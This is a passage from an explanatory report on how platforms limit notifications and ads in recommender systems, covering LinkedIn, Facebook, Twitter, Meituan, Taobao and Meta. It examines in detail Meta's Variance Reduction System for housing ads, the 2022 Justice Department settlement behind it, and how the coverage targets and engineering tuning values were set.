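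In the live test, the policy without this guard sent 7.72% more notifications than the supervised system it was meant to replace, and weekly active users fell by 0.69%. With the guard, notification volume fell by 1.73% and weekly active users rose by 0.18%. LinkedIn gave the guarded version to all users. The policy for queued notifications worked without the guard.

LinkedIn has since tried a different kind of model. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the logged action from the user's history and the results that followed. In live use, engineers request a good outcome, such as one around the 70th percentile for similar situations, and the model picks the action that usually goes with it. Engineers can change the percentile separately for clicks, visits and volume without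 retraining the model. The reward includes an adaptive volume penalty, but Ocejo and colleagues don't explain how it adapts.

| LinkedIn policy | Compared with | Sessions | Notifications sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | supervised model with threshold τ | +0.30% | −3.49% | +4.53% |
| Prabhakar and colleagues, no guard | supervised model | not significant | +7.72% | −7.79% |
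| Prabhakar and colleagues, with guard | supervised model | +0.24% | −1.73% | +2.26% |
| Ocejo and colleagues | conservative Q-learning | +0.72% | −1.68% | not significant |

The last test covered 2% of users for one week, with click rate as a guardrail metric. The new model also had more than ten times as many input features as the old one, so the gain doesn't come from the training method alone. But Ocejo and colleagues report that conservative Q-learning became unstable when they gave it the extra features.

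### Two other ways to hold volume down

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018) describes a Facebook policy trained with a reward for activity on the platform and a penalty for every notification. The policy sends a notification only if the estimated advantage of sending it exceeds a threshold. A feedback controller adjusts this threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the previous system's. The new policy can therefore change who gets notifications, and when, without changing the overall volume much. The paper reports a significant improvement in activity for certain types of notification but gives no figures.

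Twitter set a hard limit on how many notifications each user could receive in a day, with a different maximum for each of six types of user. O'Brien and colleagues added a learned filter that works within this limit. The filter tracks how many notifications in a row a user has opened or ignored, because in the logs, users who had just opened several were more likely to open the next.

The team couldn't tell from the logs how much of this pattern the notifications caused, because someone who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends would produce the same streaks. They therefore tried assuming that 20%, 40% or 60% of the effect was causal, and calculated for each type of user and streak the lowest score at which a notification was worth sending.

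The 20% version did best. Although its daily maximum was two notifications higher than usual, it sent 5.8% fewer notifications than the existing filter, raised the open rate by 8.0% and increased daily active users by 0.20%. The other two versions sent about 13% fewer notifications, but daily active users fell by 0.34% and 0.22%. Those groups also had different daily maximums, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the causal assumption. O'Brien and colleagues don't report a full launch.

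### Placing ads on Meituan

*Cross DQN* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that decides which slots hold ads on each screen of the feed at Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery platform. With five slots, the action (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) puts ads in the second and fifth. The state describes the available ads and ordinary items, the user and the context. The reward is the sum of ad revenue, the fees Meituan earns on orders, and a weighted user experience score. That score, before weighting, is 2 for an order, 1 for a click without an order and 0 for neither.

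An ad can also change how often people click on the items around it, so the network evaluates each possible arrangement as a whole instead of adding up a separate score for each item.

The problem statement is a constrained Markov decision process in which the share of ads over a week must stay within a set distance of a target δ. In training, this becomes an extra term in the loss:

total loss = Q-network loss + α × (δ − average share of ads in the batch)².

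A batch contains 8,192 recorded decisions. Gradient-based training can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice of the single best arrangement, so the calculation uses a weighted average over all arrangements, with most of the weight on those that look best.

If the target is 20% and one five-slot screen has no ads while another has two, the average is 20% and the extra term is zero. Applying the target to each screen separately would penalize both by 0.04 and push the system towards one ad on each. Taobao's earlier reinforcement learning system, described in *Learning Adaptive Display Exposure for Real-Time Advertising* (2018), was closer to this per-screen approach. According to Liao and colleagues, it set a target for each hour and applied it to every request within that hour.

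The extra term is a soft limit, and α sets its strength. It seems to matter more for stability than for revenue. When Liao and colleagues removed it and instead matched the share of ads by changing the reward weights, ad revenue fell by only 0.8% and fees by 0.2% in offline tests. In live use, the model picks the arrangement with the highest estimated value, and they describe no controller that would correct the share of ads if traffic changed.

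The live A/B test compared Cross DQN against fixed ad positions, with the same total share of ads in both versions. Ad revenue rose by 12.9%, fees by 10.2% and the experience score by 9.1%. Meituan then fully deployed the system to more than 300 million customers. Because both versions showed the same share of ads, the test supports the new placement but can't show whether that share was right for users. The experience score is a proxy for successful shopping and doesn't measure annoyance. Meituan's follow-up, *Learning List-wise Representation in Reinforcement Learning for Ads Allocation* (2022), again kept the total share equal when it compared a new model with Cross DQN.

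### Two levels of limits on Taobao

In *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) chose a simpler method than reinforcement learning for Taobao. They argue that reinforcement learning is too heavy and fragile for a large live feed, although Meituan had already deployed it.

Their system caps the average share of ads across all requests and also applies two hard limits within each request. The first ad can't appear above a certain slot, and consecutive ads must be a minimum distance apart. A search program builds possible arrangements slot by slot and discards any that break these rules. Among the rest, it picks the one with the highest

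added value − ρ × expected number of ads,

where added value is the gain in revenue and user response over showing no ads. The threshold ρ works like a multiplier. If even the best arrangement gains less than ρ per ad, the request gets none.

A controller keeps updating ρ after launch. If the recent share of ads is 12% and the target is 10%, the share is 20% too high, and a controller with a learning rate of 0.5 raises ρ by 10%. Over two weeks on the Taobao homepage, this kept the share closer to its target than fixed ad positions did. With fixed positions, the share drifts because people scroll to different depths.

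During one live week in six parts of the app, ad revenue was 3.6% to 11.6% higher than with fixed ad positions, and the value of goods sold was 1.0% to 8.7% higher. The team had adjusted the balance between the two goals for each part to make sure the results were positive. On the homepage, the average ad moved from the 33rd position to the 120th, so people who scroll a long way probably saw more of the ads.

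### Adjusting ads by session or search

Meta's newer system chooses whether to show few or many ads in each session. Its state includes the choices made in earlier sessions, so the system can account for their lasting effects. The reward is ad revenue plus a fixed weight times engagement. Because the full model would slow the app down, Meta trained a simpler decision tree to imitate it and deployed the tree on several products.

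Engineers can use the system to increase ad value while keeping the loss of engagement below a threshold, or to recover engagement while holding ad value steady. Liu and colleagues report a three-week test of the second use. Meta cut ad impressions by about 0.5% in two groups, choosing sessions with the model in one and at random in the other. Time spent rose by similar amounts, 0.10% and 0.08%. The random cuts reduced ad value by 0.25%, while the model's cuts had no significant effect on it. Liu and colleagues divide the gain in time spent by the loss in ad value and report an efficiency of 50 for the model and 0.32 for random cuts. The model's loss was 0.002%, which is too close to zero for the ratio to mean much. They saw similar trends in three-month experiments.

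*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a deployed search advertising system that varies the number of ads by query and reserves 10% of its decisions for exploration. The system raised ad income without a proportionate loss of conversions, though conversions may still have fallen somewhat.

### An average can hide heavy exposure

These systems place their limits at different levels:

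| Platform | What the system limits | Where the limit applies | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, urgent notifications | volume, through a price per notification | each send, with no maximum | soft |
| LinkedIn, 2025 model | one notification per decision cycle | each user | hard |
| Facebook | share of notifications sent | average over traffic | soft |
| Twitter | notifications per day | each user | hard |
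| Meituan | share of ads over a week | average over all requests | soft |
| Taobao | share of ads | average over all requests | soft |
| Taobao | first ad position and gap between ads | each request | hard |
| Meta | loss of engagement | average over traffic | soft |

If 100 people each see 50 items, a target of 10% ads on average allows 500 ads in total. A system could meet that target by showing 25 ads to each of 20 people and none to the other 80. Ads would then make up half of what those 20 people saw.

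Taobao's rules limit the ads shown in each request. In the team's simulations, the first ad could appear no higher than slot 5, and ads had to be at least four positions apart, so at most 12 ads fit into 50 slots, or 24%. These rules still allow ads to be spread unevenly across users. If 100 people each made one request, the system could show 12 ads to each of 30 people and two to each of the other 70. Ads would fill 10% of slots on average, but the first group would see six times as many as the second. The rules also apply separately to each request, so someone who loads the feed ten times in a day could see 120 ads. Preventing that would require a limit on each user's daily total.

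These systems are partly meant to show some users more ads than others, because platforms earn more by showing more ads to people who respond well and fewer to those who don't. Many of the people who see more ads may not mind, but a click is weak evidence that someone wants more of them. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how many ads the most exposed users saw.

Limits for each user also have a drawback, because a fixed daily maximum blocks some notifications that the user would have welcomed. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone following a breaking story, who may want many notifications that day and few on other days. Court-ordered muting of teenagers' notifications has a similar drawback, but it sets a limit that high predicted engagement can't override.

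## How does Meta's system even out who sees housing ads?

A feed can also show ads unevenly to men and women or to different racial groups, which for housing ads may be illegal discrimination. In January 2023, Meta began running its Variance Reduction System on US housing ads. The system compares the people who see each ad with the people who could have seen it, and changes the ad's bids to bring the makeup of the two groups closer together. Meta built it under a 2022 settlement with the US government, summarized on the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page. By late October 2023, Meta had extended it to US employment and credit ads, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

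Most of what is known about the design comes from Meta itself, mainly from *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

### How an ad aimed at everyone reaches a skewed audience

The highest bidder does not always win Meta's ad auctions. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a white paper, explains that the software scores each ad as

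total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will click. The ad with the highest total value wins.

Suppose a landlord bids $5 per click and targets men and women alike. The model predicts a 2% chance of a click for each woman and 1.6% for each man. Ignoring ad quality, the ad scores 10 cents for women and 8 cents for men. If the best rival ad always scores 9 cents, every woman sees the landlord's ad and no man does. In practice, the best rival score varies between auctions, so the ad usually reaches some men too, but a small difference in predictions can still produce a much larger difference in who sees the ad.

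*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed this kind of skew on Facebook and found that an ad's content and budget both contributed. One of the researchers, Miranda Bogen, later joined Meta and co-wrote its papers on the new system.

Stereotyped predictions are only one cause of a skewed audience. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) also points to competition between advertisers, citing an earlier study in which ads for science and technology jobs went disproportionately to men because women were more expensive to reach. Groups may also respond to an ad at different rates, in which case even a perfectly accurate model would produce a skewed audience.

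Hiding gender and race from the software therefore doesn't solve the problem. Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by age, gender or zip code, and it has worked to remove inputs that state protected traits from the models that deliver these ads. The Variance Reduction System instead tries to close any gap in who sees the ads, whether the cause is prediction, competition or chance.

### Measuring the gap

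An ad's eligible audience consists of everyone who matches its targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's apps in the past 30 days, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain. For each demographic group g, the system calculates two shares:

eligible ratio(g) = impressions of all ads shown to eligible people in group g ÷ impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience

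delivery ratio(g) = impressions of this ad shown to group g ÷ all impressions of this ad

The delivery variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ Σ |delivery ratio(g) − eligible ratio(g)|.

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would match the eligible audience exactly. (This has nothing to do with variance in the statistical sense.)

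The same formula covers race. Suppose the eligible ratios for Black, Hispanic, white and other users are 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and the delivery ratios are 30%, 15%, 47% and 8%. The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is again 10%.

The eligible ratio is based on impressions, so heavy users count for more. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women match the targeting, but the men see 20 ads a day on average and the women 30, the eligible ratio is 40% men. Meta uses recent impressions because it can't know who will open its apps while the ad is running.

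Whether this baseline is right depends partly on what counts as fair. Timmaraju and colleagues interpret the system's goal in two ways. If matching the targeting makes someone "qualified" to see an ad, the system aims at equal opportunity, where qualified people have the same chance of seeing it whatever their gender or race. If targeting only roughly describes who might be interested, the system aims at demographic parity, which ignores qualifications. Meta concedes in the white paper that the baseline ignores differences in interest among eligible people. The baseline also does not correct for existing segregation. If 90% of the eligible audience around an apartment building is white, an ad that goes 90% to white users has no variance.

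### Noisy counts and estimated race

The system counts an ad's impressions in batches of a fixed size, k. It doesn't adjust bids during the first batch. After each batch, it updates the totals and uses them to adjust bids during the next one. The white paper gives k = 15 as an example, but Imana and colleagues note that Meta has not disclosed the actual number.

Before using the totals, the system adds random noise to each group's count. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to work out from a total whether any one person's data went into it. One impression can change a count by at most 1, so with normally distributed noise the standard deviation is

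σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Meta has not disclosed its values. If ε were just under 1 and δ were one in 100,000, σ would be about 5 impressions, which is a lot for a batch of 15.

The system adds fresh noise to each batch, so over N batches the typical error in a total grows by a factor of √N. The number of impressions grows by a factor of N, so the error shrinks as a share of the total. The table shows this for batches of 15 and σ = 5. Its last column assumes an eligible audience split evenly between men and women, an ad that gets 40% of its impressions from men, and independent noise in the two counts.

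| Impressions so far | Typical error in a group's count | Error as a share of all impressions | Chance of wrongly concluding that women are underserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 33% | 34% |
| 150 | 16 | 11% | 9% |
| 1,500 | 50 | 3% | almost none |
| 15,000 | 158 | 1% | almost none |

Meta expects the system to work less well on ads with few impressions, and noise is one likely reason. The system also has fewer chances to correct an imbalance on these ads. Suppose men receive 40% of the first 300 impressions and the target is 50%. To reach the target, the system would have to give men about 54% of the remaining 700 impressions if the ad runs to 1,000, but 80% of the remaining 100 if it stops at 400.

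Meta uses the gender that users report and leaves impressions shown to people of unknown gender out of the variance calculation. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the RAND Corporation that combines US Census data on surnames and places. If half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain zip code, then someone with that surname and zip code has a 75% chance of being Black.

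The system collects the surnames and zip codes of an ad's viewers until it has a full batch, then sends the batch to a separate tool. The tool returns only totals by racial group, which the system adds to the ad's running count before clearing the batch. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta assigns people to their most likely group using a 50% threshold. This can distort the totals. If 100 viewers each have a 60% chance of being white, the tool counts 100 white viewers when the expected number is 60. An outside reviewer accepted the threshold as standard practice, but noted that it may affect the measured variance.

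The surname method distinguishes six groups, but Meta combines the smallest into "other" because it could not keep batches short and still protect very small groups. The system therefore can't detect that an ad reaches no Asian users if the ad reaches enough extra Native American or multiracial users to offset the shortfall.

Imana and colleagues also question the purpose of the noise, since the method for estimating race is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate. Meta says the noise helps prevent the system from learning individuals' demographics precisely and acting on them.

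### From browsing history to a bid

When a housing ad enters an auction, the system uses a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the user's past behaviour, rather than looking up her gender or race. Meta produces the embedding by training a neural network to predict clicks. The network has one branch for users and one for ads, and the user branch outputs the embedding. The engineers exclude inputs that directly contain protected traits or are derived from them, and they recalculate the embeddings every day.

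Meta then uses two policies, which it calls controllers, one for gender and one for estimated race. Each outputs a vote on whether to raise the bid for this user. Their inputs are the user's embedding and the sign of the ad's latest variance for each group, which shows whether the group has had more or less than its share. They don't receive the size of the gap, so they treat a 1% gap the same as a 20% gap.

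The two controllers' votes count equally and a tie means no adjustment, so the bid rises only if both vote to raise it. Timmaraju and colleagues also tried giving more weight to whichever trait had the larger variance, but equal voting worked best in their experiments.

When an ad has reached too few women and too few Black users, both controllers should vote to raise the bid for a user whose embedding resembles those of Black women. For a white woman or a Black man, the votes would split and the bid would stay the same.

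A second version of the system lowers any bid it would otherwise have left unchanged. As Timmaraju and colleagues describe it, this includes ties. A Black man would then be less likely to see the ad than without the system, even though the ad had reached too few Black users.

The system changes the bid with a multiplier:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid.

The advertiser's bid here is the value of the whole impression and already accounts for the chance of a click. If the landlord's bid is 8 cents, the quality bid is 1 cent, and the top ad in the auction scores 11 cents, the landlord's bid needs a multiplier of (11 − 1)/8 = 1.25 to tie with the top ad.

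Meta uses one fixed multiplier for all increases rather than calculating one for each auction. It is high enough that it would have put a housing ad first in about 40% of past auctions. The fixed multiplier for reductions would have put the ad last in about 85% of them. A reduction therefore comes much closer to excluding someone from seeing the ad than an increase does to guaranteeing that they see it. Both are soft limits in that neither removes any options from the auction.

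The controllers stay fixed while an ad runs, but the variance they receive keeps changing. When women go from underserved to overserved, the same policy treats them differently. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for frozen policies, which was to include a running record of the shortfall in the state.

### Splitting one reward across a batch

Meta trained the controllers offline, in a simulator that re-runs logged auctions with randomly adjusted bids. A controller gets a single reward at the end of each batch:

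R = impressions shown to underserved groups − impressions shown to overserved groups.

If men are underserved and a batch of 15 impressions goes to 9 men and 6 women, the reward is 3, plus or minus the privacy noise. The reward doesn't show which impressions helped.

Timmaraju and colleagues use a method they call return decomposition, in which they train a neural network to give each impression its own score, f(s), based on the embedding and the sign of the variance. Training minimizes |Σ f(s) − R| over many batches, so that the scores in each batch add up as closely as possible to the batch's reward, R.

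Suppose men are underserved and users have only two kinds of browsing history, X and Y. A batch of ten users with history X and five with Y gets a reward of 5, and a batch of five with X and ten with Y gets −5. The only scores that add up to both rewards are +1 for X and −1 for Y. In practice, men and women often have similar histories. If 80% of the people with history X are men, X's score is about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

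The engineers also limit the training data to batches in which the simulator raised the bid for every impression, since an ad isn't expected to win without an increase. They then add a mirrored copy of each batch, with the underserved and overserved groups swapped, so that the network trains equally on both.

Once trained, the controller votes to raise the bid whenever the score is above zero, which for gender means the user is more likely than not to belong to the underserved group. In effect, the controller has learned to predict gender from behaviour without being given any individual's gender. The white paper acknowledges that the user summaries probably correlate with demographics, and the system could not work unless they did.

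Meta notes that using demographic traits directly in such decisions may sometimes not be allowed, which gives it a reason to take this indirect route. But as the system works better, its effect gets closer to that of using gender and race directly.

Timmaraju and colleagues compare the task to a contextual bandit, a problem in which each action earns a reward but doesn't affect later situations. Raising a bid doesn't change who opens the app next, and the measured variance stays the same until the batch ends, so the controller can choose the best action for each impression without looking further ahead. They consider methods that estimate long-run rewards, such as Q-learning and REINFORCE, unnecessarily complex for this task. By contrast, a notification sent today can change how the user responds tomorrow.

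The argument clearly holds within a batch. Between batches, though, the system's actions change the variance, which is part of the next state, and use up the advertiser's budget. Always pushing against the current gap is still sensible if closing the gap is the only goal. An operator who also wanted to keep costs down would have reason to plan ahead, for example by considering whether to wait for a time of day when underserved users are cheaper to reach.

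### The simulation and the live test

Timmaraju and colleagues measured how much the system reduced the share of housing ads with variance above 10%. They counted only ads with at least 300 impressions. The live results come from a two-week A/B test, with ad segments randomly assigned in equal numbers to each test group.

| Version | Setting | Reduction for gender | Reduction for estimated race |
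|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | simulation | 84.08% | 50.79% |
| Raises and lowers bids | simulation | 92.25% | 67.68% |
| Raises bids only | live test | 53.77% | 30.45% |
| Raises and lowers bids | live test | 76.36% | 53.95% |

These are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't give the share of control-group ads above the threshold. If 40% of those ads had a gender variance above 10%, the better version would have cut the share to about 9.5%. If 10% did, the share would have fallen to about 2.4%.

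The system did considerably worse live than in simulation. For gender, the version that adjusts bids both ways left 7.75% of the original problem in simulation but 23.64% in live use. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to overhead from the equipment needed to run the system on live traffic and to a simulator that doesn't perfectly reproduce live auctions, but the test didn't separate the two causes. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes one practical problem of the first kind, a delay between measuring an ad's audience and passing the result back to the system. The mismatch between the simulator and live auctions is a form of distribution shift, which better equipment wouldn't fix.

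Lowering bids helped in every comparison, and more in live use than in simulation. For gender, it increased the reduction by 8 percentage points in simulation and 23 in the live test. A plausible reason is that live auctions are less predictable, so ads that the system leaves alone win more often than they do in simulation. Timmaraju and colleagues say of the live result only that the second version "might have better variance reduction capability", and they report no margins of error.

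The results for race were worse than for gender in every row, which the paper doesn't explain. The system has to balance four groups instead of two, and the surname method adds errors. The test also used the surname method to measure the outcome, so its results apply to estimated race and could differ for self-reported race.

The improvement was fastest in the first few days and then levelled off, usually after about two weeks. The test was therefore long enough to show the initial effect but provides little evidence of how well that effect lasts.

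### What the system optimizes and leaves out

Most of the other systems described so far maximize revenue or engagement within limits. In Meta's system, the learned part optimizes only for demographic balance, while the ordinary auction still selects ads for their value to advertisers and users. The reward doesn't include the 10% threshold, so the controllers push every ad towards zero variance, and the engineers use the threshold only to judge the results.

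The reward also ignores how many different people see an ad. Imana and colleagues note that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero gender variance if the eligible audience is evenly split. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, that a fair system should count the people reached, because repeated showings to the same person do little to widen access.

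The system also does not have to maintain the total number of impressions. If an ad would have gone to 600 women and 400 men, cutting the women's impressions to 400 would remove the variance without helping any men. This is known as levelling down, and lowering bids makes it easier. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases where rules meant to increase fairness leave some groups significantly worse off. Imana and colleagues recommend a floor on total impressions, which would rule out the simplest form of levelling down.

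Timmaraju and colleagues also report no figures for price or for the number of people reached. Suppose an impression costs 1 cent for a woman and 1.5 cents for a man, and a $12 budget buys 600 impressions for women and 400 for men. An even split on the same budget buys 480 of each, so men gain 80 impressions, women lose 120, and the advertiser pays 4% more per impression. According to the white paper, changing the multiplier doesn't necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on rival ads. That is true of a single auction, but an advertiser whose impressions shift towards more expensive users will still get fewer impressions for the same budget. In later independent tests, the system reached fewer people at a higher cost per person.

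At launch, the system covered gender and estimated race. It did not cover age, which Meta had planned to include, or traits such as disability and national origin. It treats gender and race separately, so if an eligible audience consists of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, an ad shown only to the Black men and white women has zero variance on both measures.

Evening out one kind of ad may also displace other ads. Meta asks whether it makes sense to spread a job ad evenly if one group is much less interested in that job and, as a result, misses ads for work it would prefer. Imana and colleagues suggest that users could decide whether Meta personalizes their housing, job and credit ads.

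Advertisers also have little control over the system. Corpus and Koenecke note that a public agency may want to reach Spanish speakers, or an audience that matches the local population rather than Facebook's users, but the system gives it no way to request either. The system also doesn't show advertisers when it has changed their bids or what the changes cost them.

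## Who sets the limits, and how are their values chosen?

Meta had to negotiate the coverage targets for its housing ads with the US Justice Department, which is unusual among these systems. State law set some of New York's limits, such as the rule that a warrant must come before a levy. Advertisers set limits themselves when they enter a daily budget and a target return. Most often, the operator's engineers choose the value, as Kuaishou's did when they gave every secondary response the same multiplier. Outsiders usually can't see the values engineers choose, though they can read statutes and court filings.

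### A settlement with the numbers left blank

The Meta case began in August 2018, when an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint. The department charged the company with housing discrimination in March 2019, and Meta chose to have the charge heard in federal court. The two sides then negotiated for more than three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022).

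On June 21, 2022, the U.S. government sued Meta and filed a settlement the same day. It alleged that Meta had let advertisers target housing ads by protected traits such as race and sex, and that two sets of Meta's algorithms relied partly on such traits. One set found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and the other decided who saw each ad. Meta denied the allegations. Under the settlement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to stop using the similar-audience tool for housing ads, build a new delivery system and pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty.

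The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) specified how to measure the gap but left the targets to be negotiated later. It made the impression-weighted eligible audience the baseline and required measurements for sex and estimated race. Meta and the department had until mid-December to agree on targets, and Meta had to share its latest test results each month while preparing its proposal. If they failed to agree, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and the government could go back to court.

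Both sides therefore had a reason to reach an agreement. Meta wanted to avoid a trial but had little reason to promise more than its tests showed it could deliver. The department could threaten to resume the lawsuit, but resuming it would have meant losing the new system, at least for a while.

A federal judge approved the settlement on June 27, 2022, before the targets had been set. His role was narrow in any case. According to the memorandum, courts ask whether such a settlement is fair, reasonable and not harmful to the public interest, and otherwise defer to the government on policy. After a short extension, the two sides signed a separate agreement on the targets on January 6, 2023, and reported them to the court three days later.

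### The targets

In that joint letter, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed the coverage Meta had to reach by three dates:

| Housing ads | Trait | Variance no higher than | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
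| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

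The last column applied from the end of 2023 until the settlement's planned end on June 27, 2026. During that period, for example, at least 91.7% of the larger ads had to have a variance of 10% or less for sex.

The 300-impression tier also includes the larger ads, so its target is looser for small ads than it appears. Suppose ads with more than 1,000 impressions make up 80% of that tier and exactly meet their 61.0% target for race. Meta could then meet the 56.8% target for the whole tier with only 40% of the smaller ads under the 5% threshold. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions have no target.

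The counting rules also affect which ads the targets cover. During 2023, an ad counted only if it started and finished within the same four-month reporting period, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance. Long-running campaigns could therefore be left out. From 2024, Meta planned to count every ad that finished during the period, whenever it had started. The targets agreement also specifies the privacy noise and lets Meta measure the eligible audience from a sample of users, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

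Nothing happens to an individual ad that misses the threshold. If Meta misses a target for one period, it has to explain why and say how it will fix the problem. After two misses in a row, either side can start a dispute process that allows at least 60 days of talks before the government can go to court.

### No published reason for the numbers

The letter to the court lists the targets without explaining them. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its public announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, that it had concluded the system would substantially reduce the variances, but it did not explain why 91.7% was enough or why the thresholds were 10% and 5%.

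Meta explains in its white paper why it can't eliminate variance. The privacy noise adds error, small ads give the system few chances to make corrections, and a big cultural event can bring an unexpected mix of people online while an ad runs. These are good reasons for a target below 100%, but they would justify 85% or 95% equally well.

The numbers most likely came from Meta's own tests. The settlement required Meta to report its results every month and work toward a proposal, and figures like 84.5% look more like measurements with a margin than numbers chosen on principle. The targets are lower for race than for sex, as Meta's live test would suggest, and higher for larger ads, where Meta expected the system to work better. If so, the targets describe what the system could achieve by the end of 2023, not how much skew is acceptable in housing ads.

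The public documents also omit the share of ads that would have met the thresholds without the system, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the targets were. If 41% of ads had started above the 10% threshold, the gender improvement from Meta's live test would bring coverage to about 90%, roughly the final target for the 300-impression tier, but it would bring coverage to 95% if only 20% had. The department may well have seen the starting figures in the monthly meetings.

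### What a 10% threshold allows

The thresholds protect small groups less than large ones. Suppose 12% of an ad's eligible audience is Black, but only 2% of its impressions go to Black users and the difference goes to white users. The variance is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%, so the ad passes even though Black users got a sixth of their proportional share. At the 5% threshold, an ad could pass without reaching anyone in a group that makes up 5% of the audience. A limit on the ratio of each group's share of impressions to its share of the eligible audience would catch both cases.

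Every ad also counts equally, whether it has 1,500 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, assuming they are similar in size to housing ads. The 81.0% target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the threshold. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were a random sample. The researchers recommend separate targets for different levels of spending and audience size.

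The agreed targets wouldn't stop Meta from neglecting large ads, but this doesn't show that it does, and there is some reason to doubt it. The system has more chances to correct a large ad, so the ads that miss the threshold are probably smaller than average.

Imana and colleagues also found some evidence that the negotiated targets matter. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which have no court-agreed targets. The researchers ran the same hair product ad under different labels, expecting it to skew toward Black women. Labelled as a housing ad, it went to Black users 43–44% of the time, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. Labelled as a job or credit ad, it went to Black users 55–60% of the time, not much less than the 60–65% with no label.

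The evidence comes from one ad shown to three audiences, and the researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio themselves. Still, the gap is large and appeared in all three. Meta may allow more variance for job and credit ads, or may have tuned the system less carefully for them. Either way, the voluntary version did not work like the housing one, though an advertiser might have assumed it did.

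### How engineers settle on a value

When no regulator sets the limits, engineers mostly find values by trial and error. According to Timmaraju and colleagues, designers of a system with several goals typically combine them into one reward, train a policy, look at how it behaves, and change the reward until they are satisfied. Meta avoids a combined reward by using separate controllers for gender and race, but its engineers still chose the voting rule and the bid multipliers.

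Live tests make the choice better informed. Suppose engineers at a video app try three weights on comments, each on a small share of users:

| Weight on comments | Watch time | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.5% | −3% |
| Medium | +0.3% | −1% |
| High | 0% | 0% |

If they launch the medium weight, they have given up 0.2 points of watch time to save 2 points of comments, but declined to give up another 0.3 to save 1 more. They have therefore implicitly valued a point of comments at between 0.1 and 0.3 points of watch time. The test measured the trade-off between the two metrics, but not how much a comment was worth.

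Trying every combination becomes impractical, since three weights with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations. In *Online Parameter Selection for Web-based Ranking Problems* (2018), Agarwal, Basu and colleagues at LinkedIn automated the search with Bayesian optimization. The software tries a few settings on live traffic and fits a statistical model that predicts the results of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries settings that are predicted to do well, or whose predictions are uncertain enough that they might, updates the model, and repeats. LinkedIn fully deployed the method on its main feed.

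People have to decide how to balance clicks, job applications and other results in a single score, and the software then finds the weights that maximize that score. Agarwal and colleagues automate this search, but they assume that the company already knows which balance it wants for business reasons.

### Guardrails and tolerated losses

Guardrail metrics limit which changes can launch, whatever method produced the changes. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's approach. A change should improve at least one success metric, and the test has to show that no guardrail metric has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. The change must also pass checks for clear deterioration and for problems with the test.

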